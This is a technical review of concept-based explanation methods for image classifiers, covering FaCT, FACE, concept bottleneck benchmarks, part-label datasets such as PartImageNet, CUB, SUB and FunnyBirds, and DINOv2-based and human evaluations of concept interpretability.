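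FaCT deals with evidence that a dictionary leaves out by changing the classifier so that its predictions depend only on the concepts. FACE, a newer method, instead keeps the classifier unchanged and looks for concepts that preserve its predictions.

### FaCT's exact contributions

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had to remove every constant term to divide a logit exactly among FaCT's concepts. If a layer computes 2x + 1 and a concept sets x to 3, the concept contributes 6 of the output of 7, but the remaining 1 belongs to no concept.

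FaCT's B-cos layers have no such constants. Each unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where x is the input and B is a fixed number. The second factor reduces the output when the input points in a different direction from w. For any given image, this factor is a known number, so the unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A stack of such layers is again a weighted sum.

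The sparse autoencoder has no constants either. Its only other operation, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which is the same as multiplying each value by 1 or 0. The logit for a class is therefore exactly the sum of

contribution of concept k = Σ (weight × strength of k), over all locations in the grid

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used pretrained B-cos networks and kept their weights fixed. Adding the autoencoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3% in every network and layer they selected. On CUB, it lowered accuracy by less than 1% in the last two blocks of a ResNet-34. A DenseNet-121 took 108 to 112 seconds to process 50,000 images with the autoencoder and 104 seconds without it. The loss in accuracy is small, but the explanation applies to the altered network, not the original.

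Exact contributions also don't predict exactly how the output changes when a concept is removed, because the weights depend on the input. Suppose two concepts have strengths of 3 and 4, B is 2 and w is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 1 and the output is 5, of which the first concept contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2. Without the second concept, the cosine falls to 0.6 and the output to 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The output falls by 3.92 rather than the 3.2 that the second concept contributed, so deletion tests provide information that the sum of contributions alone does not.

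Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran such tests on 50 ImageNet classes, with eight images from each. They compared FaCT's contributions with Sobol indices and with Saliency, the plain derivative that TCAV uses. All three measures ranked the same concepts in the same network, so differences between dictionaries could not affect the result. In both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, removing concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions lowered the logit and the overall accuracy fastest. The advantage was largest in earlier layers.

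The comparison could have been more favourable to Sobol indices. Their accuracy depends on the number of random samples, and the FaCT experiments used 4 sets of samples where CRAFT uses 32. Even 4 sets required more than 32,000 runs per image because the dictionary is so large. Saliency is also a weak baseline, since it doesn't account for a concept's strength. Gradient × input or integrated gradients would be a stronger one, since both are optimal in a linear last layer and need much less computation than Sobol indices.

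In the earlier layers, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small group of concepts that were active in every image and probably represent the average activation. Every normal activation contains these concepts, so accuracy may have collapsed more because the activations were unfamiliar than because evidence was lost. When the researchers kept these concepts, the collapse disappeared, but FaCT's contributions still gave the steepest curves. Setting a concept to its average strength instead of zero would also limit this problem, since it would barely change a concept that is equally active everywhere.

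The researchers measured accuracy as well as the logit because a concept can raise a logit without affecting the decision. In one photograph of basketball that FaCT classified as volleyball, concepts for the ball, jerseys and players' limbs contributed to both the "basketball" and "volleyball" logits. If a ball concept adds 4 to each, removing it lowers both by 4 and doesn't change which is higher. The optimality theorem covers only a single logit, so it doesn't guarantee the best order of removal for lowering accuracy.

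### FACE's penalty for changed predictions

NMF finds concepts that reconstruct activations well, but even small reconstruction errors can substantially change the classifier's output. For example, an error of 0.1 in a direction that the last layer multiplies by 50 changes a logit by 5. A much larger error has no effect if the last layer multiplies its direction by zero.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a ResNet-34 and images it had classified correctly. After they replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, the classifier recognised only 40% of the trains. For English springers, a breed of dog, the top answer stayed correct, but the probabilities changed considerably.

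FACE adds a second term to the quantity that NMF minimises:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p holds the class probabilities from the original activations and q those from the rebuilt ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. λ controls how much matching the predictions counts relative to reconstructing the activations closely. The strengths and concept vectors still can't be negative. With this penalty, FACE kept the correct answer for every image in the demonstration.

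Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, another NMF method, using 25 concepts per class. They used ten ImageNet classes, five COCO classes and four attributes from the face dataset CelebA, such as grey hair. The table shows the results for ResNet-34. The deletion score here is the area above the accuracy curve, so higher is better for both deletion and insertion.

| Dataset | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
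|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

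ICE had the lowest reconstruction error on every dataset but never the lowest KL divergence, so close reconstruction doesn't guarantee similar predictions. FACE had the best KL divergence, insertion and deletion scores on every dataset, and this also held when the classifier was MobileNetV2.

On ImageNet, FACE reduced the KL divergence slightly with ResNet-34, from CRAFT's 0.240 to 0.220, and much more with MobileNetV2, from 0.400 to 0.221. Pinsker's inequality limits the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities to √(2 × KL). For a KL divergence of 0.220, that limit is 0.66 out of a possible 2. The penalty therefore still allows noticeable changes in the predictions on ImageNet, although the limit is much lower on CelebA.

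The deletion score on ImageNet improved far more than the KL divergence did, perhaps because FACE concentrates importance in fewer concepts. Its Gini index, which is higher when a few concepts have most of the importance, was 0.895, compared with 0.835 for CRAFT. This concentration improves the deletion score whatever the concepts mean. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one concept that detects the whole class, such as "rabbit". Removing it would destroy the prediction at once, but the concept would be useless as an explanation of why the classifier predicted "rabbit".

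FACE's concepts seem more specific than that. For rabbits, its most important concept was body fur, while CRAFT's was the head. For grey hair, FACE highlighted facial features and CRAFT highlighted the hair itself. Bhusal and colleagues interpret FACE's concepts as closer to what the classifier uses, but they did not test whether people understand them.

The penalty's weight, λ, also needs tuning. On ImageNet and COCO, a λ of 0.00001 improved the deletion and insertion scores, while values of 1,000 or more made them sharply worse. On CelebA, the scores kept improving up to a λ of about 100,000. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, since four probabilities are easier to match than a thousand.

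### Deletion results for concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes its class scores from its concepts alone, so researchers can delete concepts without first fitting a dictionary. CBM-Bench includes deletion and insertion tests called "output completeness". Unlike the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, these tests mainly measure whether a few concepts provide most of the evidence.

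Alshami and colleagues rank concepts separately for each class, by the average absolute change in the correct class's logit when they set a concept to zero. They then remove concepts in that order and calculate the area under the accuracy curve. The area is lower when accuracy falls faster, but it is also low for a model that is inaccurate from the start, so the table includes each model's accuracy with all its concepts.

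| Model | CUB: accuracy | CUB: area | PartImageNet: accuracy | PartImageNet: area | Pascal-Part: accuracy | Pascal-Part: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 70% | 0.097 | 71% | 0.062 | 80% | 0.111 |
| CEM | 73% | 0.465 | 75% | 0.502 | 81% | 0.417 |
| MCBM | 74% | 0.114 | 72% | 0.089 | 83% | 0.143 |
| AR-CBM | 72% | 0.088 | 9% | 0.010 | 58% | 0.127 |
| SCBM-G | 73% | 0.074 | 10% | 0.008 | 52% | 0.112 |
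| SCBM-A | 73% | 0.071 | 10% | 0.010 | 70% | 0.191 |

The last three are "hard" models, which pass only a yes or no for each concept to the final layer. The others are "soft" and pass continuous values. Alshami and colleagues conclude that hard models rely more sharply on a small set of concepts. The CUB results support this, but the results on the other datasets do not. On PartImageNet, dividing each area by the model's starting accuracy gives 0.08 to 0.11 for the hard models and 0.09 for the original soft model. On Pascal-Part, the same calculation gives 0.22 to 0.27 for the hard models and 0.14 for the original model.

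CEM is the exception on all three datasets, with a deletion area of more than half its starting accuracy. It represents each concept with 16 numbers instead of one, and seems to spread the evidence for a class over many concepts, so removing a few leaves enough evidence in the rest to identify the class.

The insertion results need careful interpretation because the original model's insertion area on CUB was 0.742, although its accuracy with all concepts was only 70%. The model must therefore have been more accurate with some incomplete sets of concepts than with the full set. This is probably because the order of insertion depends on the image's correct class, so restoring the concepts that matter most for that class reveals information about the answer.

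Deletion also can't show that a concept's value means what its name suggests. PartImageNet has 40 part labels for 158 classes, and a classifier given the correct labels reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models' accuracy of 71% to 75% must therefore come partly from extra information in their concept values. Setting "quadruped head" to zero removes that extra information along with any information about the head, so a large fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model used the head.

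Alshami and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell sharply after they removed a few concepts from the five models that discover their own. The main exception was CFM, whose accuracy fell more gradually on CUB and PartImageNet. On Pascal-Part, several models kept some accuracy after losing most of their concepts, probably because of constant terms in the final layer. With every concept set to zero, a model with these terms predicts the same class for every image and is correct on the images that belong to that class.

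## Do part labels cover what classifiers use?

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues argue that benchmarks based on part labels can count a good concept as a failure when annotators have not outlined what it responds to. The labels do omit a lot, but this affects some scores much more than others, and the labels can still be used to test claims about the parts they cover.

### Concepts without a matching label

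Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared some of FaCT's concepts with the masks in PartImageNet. FaCT had concepts for grass, a helmet, a person, a floral dress and a ship's mast, none of which PartImageNet labels. Other concepts were finer than the labels, including a minivan's windows and chassis and a dog's blaze, the pale stripe down its face. The researchers also showed three images as colour maps made by applying PCA to DINOv2's features. Regions such as the grass and the helmet had their own colours in these maps, although the masks did not cover them.

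These examples were selected, so they show that such concepts exist but not how common they are in FaCT's dictionary. Researchers could measure this by drawing concepts at random and counting how many have no fitting label. The closest existing count is from Wang and colleagues, who had at least four times as many clusters as labelled vehicle parts.

The examples also don't show that the grass or the dress affected the classifier's answer. There is better evidence for the players' jerseys, which Ghorbani and colleagues found to be the most important concept for "basketball". FaCT could provide a more general answer. Its contributions add up exactly to the logit, so researchers could calculate how much of each logit comes from concepts outside the labelled parts.

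Whether a missing label lowers a score depends on how the score is calculated. Huang and colleagues' consistency score counts every prototype, so one that always marks grass would usually have no keypoint in its box and would fail. Pardyl and colleagues' purity score also averages over all concepts. But Wittenmayer and colleagues' locality and consistency scores use the best concept for each labelled part, so an additional grass concept doesn't lower them. It even improves their impurity score, which treats the background as another label, because the grass concept stays entirely within the background.

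Labels that are too coarse cause a different problem by giving precise concepts low locality scores. Suppose annotators outline a car's body as one part, and a dictionary divides it perfectly into windows (30% of the area), doors (45%) and bonnet (25%). The best overlap between any concept and the label is then only 0.45, so locality is low. Foreground purity would be perfect, because each concept stays inside one labelled part.

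### How well the labels predict the class

Another way to test coverage is to give a classifier only the correct part labels. Alshami and colleagues did this on PartImageNet and obtained 12% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for guessing and 77% for an ordinary ResNet-50 that sees the photographs. The three hard bottleneck models scored slightly below 12%, although they predicted 98% of the part labels correctly.

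The labels predict the class so poorly because many classes share them. A St Bernard and a tiger have the same four labelled parts, so a list of visible parts can't distinguish them. A classifier with 77% accuracy must use more than the presence of parts. That extra information could still come from inside the masks, since a tiger's stripes are on its labelled body. The 12% result is strong evidence that the labels are too coarse to explain the classifier's decisions, but it doesn't show how much the classifier relies on grass, helmets or other unlabelled things.

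CUB's labels are more detailed because they describe what the parts look like, with attributes such as "black leg" and "spotted belly". In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how well these attributes identify the species. They used the 112 attributes that researchers usually train bottleneck models on, with the original annotations, in which one paid worker described each photograph.

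The researchers coded each attribute as +1 if the worker marked it as present and −1 otherwise. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict which of 200 species each image showed from these 112 numbers alone. A small neural network reached 37.5% accuracy on the test images, ahead of logistic regression and boosted decision trees. Bottleneck models that take the photographs as input often exceed 70%.

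Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a rough reference, not an upper limit, because workers made mistakes and a label only records whether a beak has a certain shape, while a photograph can show exactly how curved it is. Keeping only the annotations that workers had marked as "definitely" correct lowered accuracy to about 25%, because it discarded almost half of the annotations.

The low accuracy on CUB has a different cause from the 12% on PartImageNet. It probably has more to do with hidden parts, variation within a species and annotation errors than with a lack of attributes. When the annotations are combined by species, all 200 species have different sets of attributes, so a perfect description of a typical bird would be enough to identify its species.

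To find the source of the models' additional accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image could affect each attribute score, and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores alone. With a ResNet-50, whose scores can depend on most or all of the image, this classifier reached 72% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43%, close to the reference, when each score depended on a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, and to 16% with patches of 9 × 9 pixels.

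Smaller patches also made the attribute scores less accurate, and the networks differed in other ways besides patch size. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that a ResNet-50's score for "curved beak" contains a lot of information from outside the beak.

### Attributes that describe the species instead of the image

Most bottleneck models for CUB learn from labels that Koh and colleagues made by majority vote. If workers marked an attribute in most photographs of a species, every photograph of that species is given that label, so a bird has a leg colour label even when its legs are hidden. The vote also removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

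Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels agreed with the original annotations for about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose to only 84% when they kept just the annotations that workers were certain about. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen an attribute that the species label marked as absent.

The researchers conclude that a model can score well above 82% on the species labels only by inferring attributes from the species. The exact limit is uncertain because some disagreements are the workers' mistakes. For example, one worker marked attributes of the body and tail in a photograph that shows only a bird's head. But many models score about 95%, and a model could score 100% by recognising the species and looking up its attributes.

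*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach et al., 2025) tests for this shortcut with images of birds that have one unusual attribute, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary Blue Jay instead. The researchers therefore generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the Blue Jay and one of a bird that the generator could easily draw with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever these were similar, and they gradually reduced this averaging so that the images could diverge. After automatic filtering and human checks, they had 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 attributes.

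The table shows how often models predicted the new attribute and the one it replaced. An ideal model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The last column shows the accuracy for all attributes on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model and training labels | Reports new attribute | Reports replaced attribute | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM, trained in two separate stages, species labels | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
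| Original CBM, trained jointly, species labels | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Separate network for each attribute, species labels | 0.4% | 0% | 79.4% |
| CEM, species labels | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Original CBM, two stages, per-image labels | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Original CBM, trained jointly, per-image labels | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

Every model detected the new attribute less than half of the time. Bader and colleagues emphasise that this is worse than a coin toss, but the comparison is somewhat misleading because a model that rarely reports any attribute will also score below 50%. The separate networks are an extreme case, since they reported almost nothing.

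The difference between the first two columns is more informative. With species labels, the original CBMs predicted the replaced attribute more often than the new one. For the Blue Jay with a yellow crown, the model predicted exactly the attributes of an ordinary Blue Jay. The synthetic birds in CBM-Bench come from SUB, and the six models Alshami and colleagues tested also predicted the replaced attribute (in 39% to 50% of cases) more often than the new one.

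The results for CEM conflict. In the table, CEM predicted the new attribute much more often than the replaced one, but the version in CBM-Bench predicted the new attribute less often (33%) than the replaced one (48%). The CBM-Bench version was also far more accurate on ordinary photographs, with 96% of attributes correct. It may have learned the species labels, and therefore the shortcut, more thoroughly.

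Training on per-image labels made the two-stage CBM less likely to report the replaced attribute, but no better at detecting the new one. The species labels therefore can't be the only cause of these errors. Certain attributes usually occur together in real birds, so a model can learn these combinations even from accurate labels.

Scores based on part labels can therefore be too low for a precise car window concept or too high for a "yellow crown" concept that ignores the crown.

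### What incomplete labels can still test

Labels that can't predict the class can still test a claim about location. A model's concept named "beak" should respond to the beak, whether or not beaks identify the species. PartImageNet's masks show where a tiger's head is, even though the label "head" can't distinguish a tiger from a St Bernard. Alshami and colleagues use the masks this way in the Energy Pointing Game, and consider the incomplete set of labels a useful stress test.

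Researchers can also leave a concept unscored if no label applies to it. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) did this in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* when they tested a post-hoc bottleneck model. To build such a model, researchers take a trained classifier and find a concept vector for each attribute by separating the activations of images with the attribute from those of images without it. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett matched 89 of CUB's 112 attributes to a body part and excluded the other 23, which describe the bird's overall size, shape or colour.

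For each image, Aysel and colleagues took the attribute that contributed most to the prediction and found the twelfth of the image where it was most active. This region contained the marked point for the correct body part in only 13.3% of cases, compared with about 8% for a random twelfth. When they enlarged the region to half of the image, it still didn't contain the point in 41% of cases. The 23 missing labels can't explain these failures, because every attribute in the test had a labelled part. The researchers describe their metrics as sanity checks, not measures of how useful a concept is.

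Saralajew and colleagues used the same approach to find which parts their patch-based model relied on. In images 224 pixels wide, they counted an attribute as correctly located if its strongest patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part. They excluded overall size, shape and primary colour.

| Body part | Correctly located, trained on species labels | Correctly located, trained on per-image labels |
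|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the model often used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. This works because the head is a good clue to the species, which determines all the labels. Per-image labels reduced the problem but did not solve it, particularly for small parts at the edge of the bird.

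Saralajew and colleagues then used a part-occlusion test to check whether each attribute's score depended on the body part it names. They blurred that part and compared the change in the score with the change from blurring a random region or an unrelated part. In the patch-based model, blurring the correct part lowered the score by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. This was 0.355 more than for a random region and 0.153 more than for an unrelated part.

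CEM's attribute scores run from 0 to 1, and blurring the correct part lowered them by 0.034. That drop was 0.017 larger than for a random region and 0.003 larger than for an unrelated part. Yet the blur changed CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Some of these changes may be a reaction to the blur itself, but a person reading the attribute scores would see almost no sign of what had changed. The test needs only the part's location, so it would work even if the full set of labels were useless for predicting the species.

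The patch-based model's better average also hides its reliance on the head. Blurring the correct part lowered its scores by 0.755 for head attributes but by only 0.135 for attributes of other parts.

Leaving concepts unscored is straightforward when their names are fixed in advance, as they are for CUB's attributes, but the concepts in a sparse autoencoder start without names. If researchers excluded every concept that fell mostly outside the labelled parts, they would exclude good grass concepts along with failed beak concepts. They would need to name the concepts before scoring them and report how many they had left out.

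The Energy Pointing Game partly solves the problem of coarse labels because it measures whether a concept stays inside a mask, not whether it fills the mask. A window concept would therefore get a full score against the label "car body". But a concept that was called "window" and responded to door handles would also get a full score, and only a finer label could detect that mistake.

### Synthetic images with known parts

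Researchers can avoid incomplete labels by generating images from a fixed list of parts. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings to attach to a plain body. They randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

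The program that draws the birds has the exact outline of every part and can draw the same image without it. The importance of a beak is how much the logit falls when the beak is missing. Hesse and colleagues also included birds with missing parts in the training set so that such images would not be unfamiliar to the classifier. If several species matched the remaining parts, they counted them all as equally correct. This approach avoids the unrealistic activations that can distort concept deletion tests.

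The program can also remove background objects one at a time. Hesse and colleagues count an object as unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%, and report the share of unimportant objects. This lets them measure whether a classifier uses something other than the labelled parts, which they couldn't do with PartImageNet's masks alone. Removing one part at a time is still limited because two parts may substitute for each other, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their importance scores approximate.

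In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) adapted Huang and colleagues' consistency and stability scores to FunnyBirds, using exact masks instead of CUB's keypoints. PIP-Net scored high on consistency but zero on a test of whether its explanations for different species highlight the parts that distinguish them.

*Measuring What Matters*, by Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), introduces two synthetic benchmarks for bottleneck models. In the first, models classify cartoon robots with nine body parts, each with two basic forms. Researchers choose the rule that connects the parts to the class, and can add errors to the labels or remove some of them. They can also label foot shape as one concept or as ten subtypes, so they can measure the effect of coarse labels directly, while the comparison with PartImageNet relied on examples.

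In the second benchmark, the model classifies completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. Each of the 27 concepts is whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true, so the correct concepts fully determine the class, unlike in PartImageNet. Any mistake must come from the model or from errors that the researchers added to its training labels. Even a model that misjudged each concept independently only 1% of the time would reject about 24% of valid boards.

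This control makes the images less realistic. Hesse and colleagues tried real photographs as backgrounds and added textures to the parts, but left both out because the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. FunnyBirds places its background objects at random, so they provide no clue to the species. In real photographs, asphalt often appears with police vans, and jerseys with basketballs. Learning such concepts would do little to help a classifier trained on FunnyBirds, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often classifiers trained on photographs depend on them.

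SUB's images are more realistic, and researchers can use them to test models trained on CUB's photographs. But Bader and colleagues kept only species that the generator drew reliably and attributes that an automatic checker could recognise, which left 33 of the 200 species. Some of the models' errors may also come from differences between generated images and photographs, although people identified the new attributes without difficulty.

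## Can one network judge another's concepts?

Scores based on DINOv2 can be used for concepts that no annotator has labelled, but they are useful only if regions with similar DINOv2 features also look alike to people. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, who introduced the C²-score, consider it an open question where DINOv2 falls short for this purpose and whether better alternatives exist.

### How the judge can be wrong

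Random errors in DINOv2's similarities have little effect on a concept's score, because the score averages the similarities of many image pairs, and fifteen images make 105 pairs. Systematic errors don't average out. If DINOv2's features depended mainly on the kind of object and very little on colour, a yellow bus, a lemon and a canary would have low similarity in every pair, and a perfectly consistent "yellow" concept would get a low score.

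The classifier and DINOv2 may also make the same mistake. Both learn from photographs, and in photographs wheels usually stand on a road. If both networks represent the wheel and the road beneath it as one thing, a concept that mixes wheel and road will get a high score, even though a person would see them as separate.

DINOv2 is hardly an independent judge of concepts that come from DINOv2. For example, researchers could create concepts by running k-means on DINOv2 vectors scaled to length 1. K-means minimises the average squared distance between the vectors and the centre of their cluster, m. For vectors of length 1, this average within a cluster is 1 − |m|², and |m|² is the average cosine over all pairs in the cluster, including each vector paired with itself. K-means therefore maximises almost exactly what a coherence score measures.

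Scoring concepts with the same features used to learn them can produce high scores even when there are no real groups. Vectors spread evenly around a circle have an average cosine similarity of 0, but if k-means divides the circle into four quarters, the average within each quarter is 0.81. The effect would be smaller in DINOv2's hundreds of dimensions, but clustering would still guarantee part of the score. Methods such as DisParQ, which learns its concepts from DINOv2's features, therefore need to be evaluated another way. Pardyl and colleagues used part labels and human participants.

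### Human ratings and the C²-score

The main human evidence for the C²-score comes from a study in which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether people could interpret FaCT's concepts. They randomly chose 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late layer of a DenseNet-121, along with 60 ordinary channels for comparison. Participants saw the ten images that activated each concept most strongly. Each FaCT concept had one version with attribution maps and one without, and nobody saw both. The 38 volunteers each answered 46 questions, rating from 1 to 5 how "interpretable and consistent" each concept was.

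For each participant, the researchers compared the ratings of late-layer concepts with the C²-scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. All 38 correlations were positive; 33 were above 0.4, and 20 of those were above 0.7. Each participant saw only about 20 late-layer concepts, so a random ranking would give a correlation above 0.4 about 3% or 4% of the time. The agreement is far too strong to be chance, even though participants in the same group rated the same concepts.

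The study supports a narrower conclusion than readers might draw from its numbers. The question combined consistency and interpretability, but a concept can be consistent and still hard to interpret, such as a particular texture that has no name. The researchers also reported no such comparison for early-layer concepts, such as colours and curves, where a judge that is good at recognising objects seems most likely to fail.

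All the concepts came from one network, so the ratings also don't test comparisons between methods. FaCT's advantage over CRAFT depends on different baselines and attribution maps, and participants rated none of CRAFT's concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a study dedicated to the score could reveal more.

### Two automatic scores that disagree

Alshami and colleagues found that two automatic metrics gave conflicting results for the five bottleneck models that discover their own concepts. One was Concept Polysemantic Entropy (CPE), which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025. All five models scored as highly polysemantic on CPE on every dataset, even CFM and MSAE, which did best on the other metric, the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS).

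CPE uses a vision-language model's descriptions of a concept's 15 strongest regions, with phrases of the same meaning merged. The score is

CPE = −Σ q ln q / ln n

where q is the share of each description and n is the number of different descriptions. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values indicate more meanings.

Alshami and colleagues object that one phrase can cover things that look different, but this would make CPE too low, so it can't explain the high scores. They also object that language can miss fine visual details, which better explains the scores. For example, if a concept responds to stripes, the model might label its regions "zebra", "shirt" and "fence".

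The formula may also contribute. Suppose the model describes 15 similar regions as "wheel", "tyre", "rim", "hubcap" and "car part", three times each, and the merging step keeps these phrases separate. CPE is then 1, the same as for a concept that responds equally to five unrelated things. When a concept has too few descriptions, the version Alshami and colleagues used adds artificial ones, each counted once. Even if all 15 regions are described as "wheel", one added description raises CPE from 0 to 0.34, and four raise it to 0.50.

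To compare both scores with human judgments, Alshami and colleagues asked 45 people about 60 concepts, divided into three groups. Each question showed five highlighted image regions. Participants agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.698, which means they disagreed about 30% as much as they would have by chance.

| Score | Correlation with human judgments | Published p-value | Approximate p-value for 60 concepts |
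|---|---|---|---|
| VPS | 0.513 | 0.023 | below 0.001 |
| CPE | 0.175 | 0.002 | 0.18 |

The published p-values can't both come from the same number of observations, because the weaker correlation has the smaller p-value. The p-value for VPS fits about 20 observations, and the one for CPE fits about 300. If both correlations came from all 60 concepts, the evidence for VPS would be stronger than published, and CPE's correlation could easily be due to chance.

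The human data favour VPS but don't settle the dispute. Alshami and colleagues note that they have not shown a significant difference between the two correlations. A correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so CPE could rank concepts poorly and still correctly indicate that most of them have several meanings. To test this, the researchers would need to report how many concepts from each model the participants considered polysemantic.

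The earlier studies that support VPS came from the models' own developers. Two members of the CBM-Bench team, Fischer and Schiele, also helped develop CFM. An independent user study would therefore be useful.

VPS also matches human judgments less closely than the Machine Interpretability Score, which had a correlation of 0.80 for individual units. That score uses a similarity measure adjusted to human judgments, while DINOv2 was trained without them. But the questions in the two studies differed, so the choice of judge may not be the only reason for the gap.

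### Human studies of similarity

A part-prototype network uses its own features to determine whether part of a new image resembles a prototype. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested whether people agree with these matches. They trained six prototype networks on images of birds, cars and a set of dogs, cats and related animals, and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

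In one experiment, participants saw two prototypes at a time and chose the good ones, with "both" and "none" as options. In another, they saw each prototype next to the region the network had matched to it, and chose the pairs that showed the same kind of thing. ACE does not classify images, so each of its pairs consisted of two patches from the same concept.

| Method | Acceptable prototypes | Similar matches |
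|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% |

No method reached 50% in the second column, although the researchers chose the prototypes that mattered most for each classification. The columns differ widely for ProtoTree, with people accepting nine out of ten of its prototypes but only about a third of its matches.

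Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier can work well with poor matches because an image only has to be closer to a prototype of the correct class than to the prototypes of other classes. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven animal classes with one prototype per class, yet its matches there showed very little similarity. DINOv2's training also doesn't directly test whether people find two regions alike.

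The results can be loosely compared with Huang and colleagues' consistency score, which uses part labels. TesNet also did better than ProtoPNet on that score, and ProtoTree's low consistency of 16.4% is more in line with its poor matches than with its well-liked prototypes. Apparently, people's ability to recognise what a single picture shows does not indicate whether the network will find the same thing in other pictures. Davoodi and colleagues did not test any automatic score, but they published their data, so other researchers could check whether DINOv2 agrees with the participants.

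Human judgments also depend on the instructions participants receive. Davoodi and colleagues told participants that a good patch contains only identifying parts of the subject, so a prototype that consistently showed grass would have counted as bad. The instructions in the FaCT study gave colours, patterns and sand on a beach as examples of valid concepts. A DINOv2-based score could therefore agree with one group of participants and disagree with the other.

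In the CRAFT study, Fel and colleagues used a task that leaves less room for such differences. They showed people five image crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and asked them to find the "intruder". The 36 machine learning experts found it 70% of the time and the 37 other participants 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For finer concepts that CRAFT extracted from an earlier layer, the two groups found it 75% and 67% of the time.

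Since all five crops came from the same class, participants could not find the intruder just by noticing a different kind of object. An automatic judge could take the same test by choosing the crop whose features are least similar to those of the other four. Researchers could then compare its answers directly with people's, without asking anyone to define "interpretable".

### Changing the judge, the upsampler and the attribution map

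If a result depends on a peculiarity of DINOv2, it should change when researchers use a different judge. Alshami and colleagues repeated the VPS calculation with OpenCLIP, which learned from images and captions, and with DINOv1, the predecessor of DINOv2. At silhouette thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10, CFM and MSAE still had the two lowest scores with both judges on all three datasets. At higher thresholds, the differences between models generally narrowed and some rankings changed, especially on CUB.

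The alternative judges are not fully independent of the models either. DN-CBM, MSAE and D-CBM all use CLIP features, and OpenCLIP is trained with the same approach as CLIP. CFM uses a network that Alshami and colleagues call DINO-CLIP, which, judging by its name, may share features with the DINO judges.

Comparing DN-CBM with MSAE avoids most of this problem. Both divide the output of the same kind of CLIP network into 6,144 concepts, and Alshami and colleagues used the same attribution method for both. Yet VPS classified far more of DN-CBM's concepts as polysemantic on COCO. This gap probably reflects a difference between the dictionaries, since the underlying features and the type of map can't explain it.

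The judge also includes the upsampler, the network that enlarges DINOv2's grid of features. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared several upsamplers. LoftUp needed centring because it produced a baseline similarity between unrelated images, and the newer AnyUp produced much less of it. The comparison used similarity maps rather than C²-scores, so it is unclear how much the choice of upsampler would change a concept's score.

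Centring makes the score depend on the dataset as well. Subtracting the average ImageNet feature leaves most of what bird photographs have in common. Every CUB photograph shows a bird, so subtracting the CUB average would remove much of what they have in common. The same "bird's head" concept could therefore score lower on CUB than on ImageNet.

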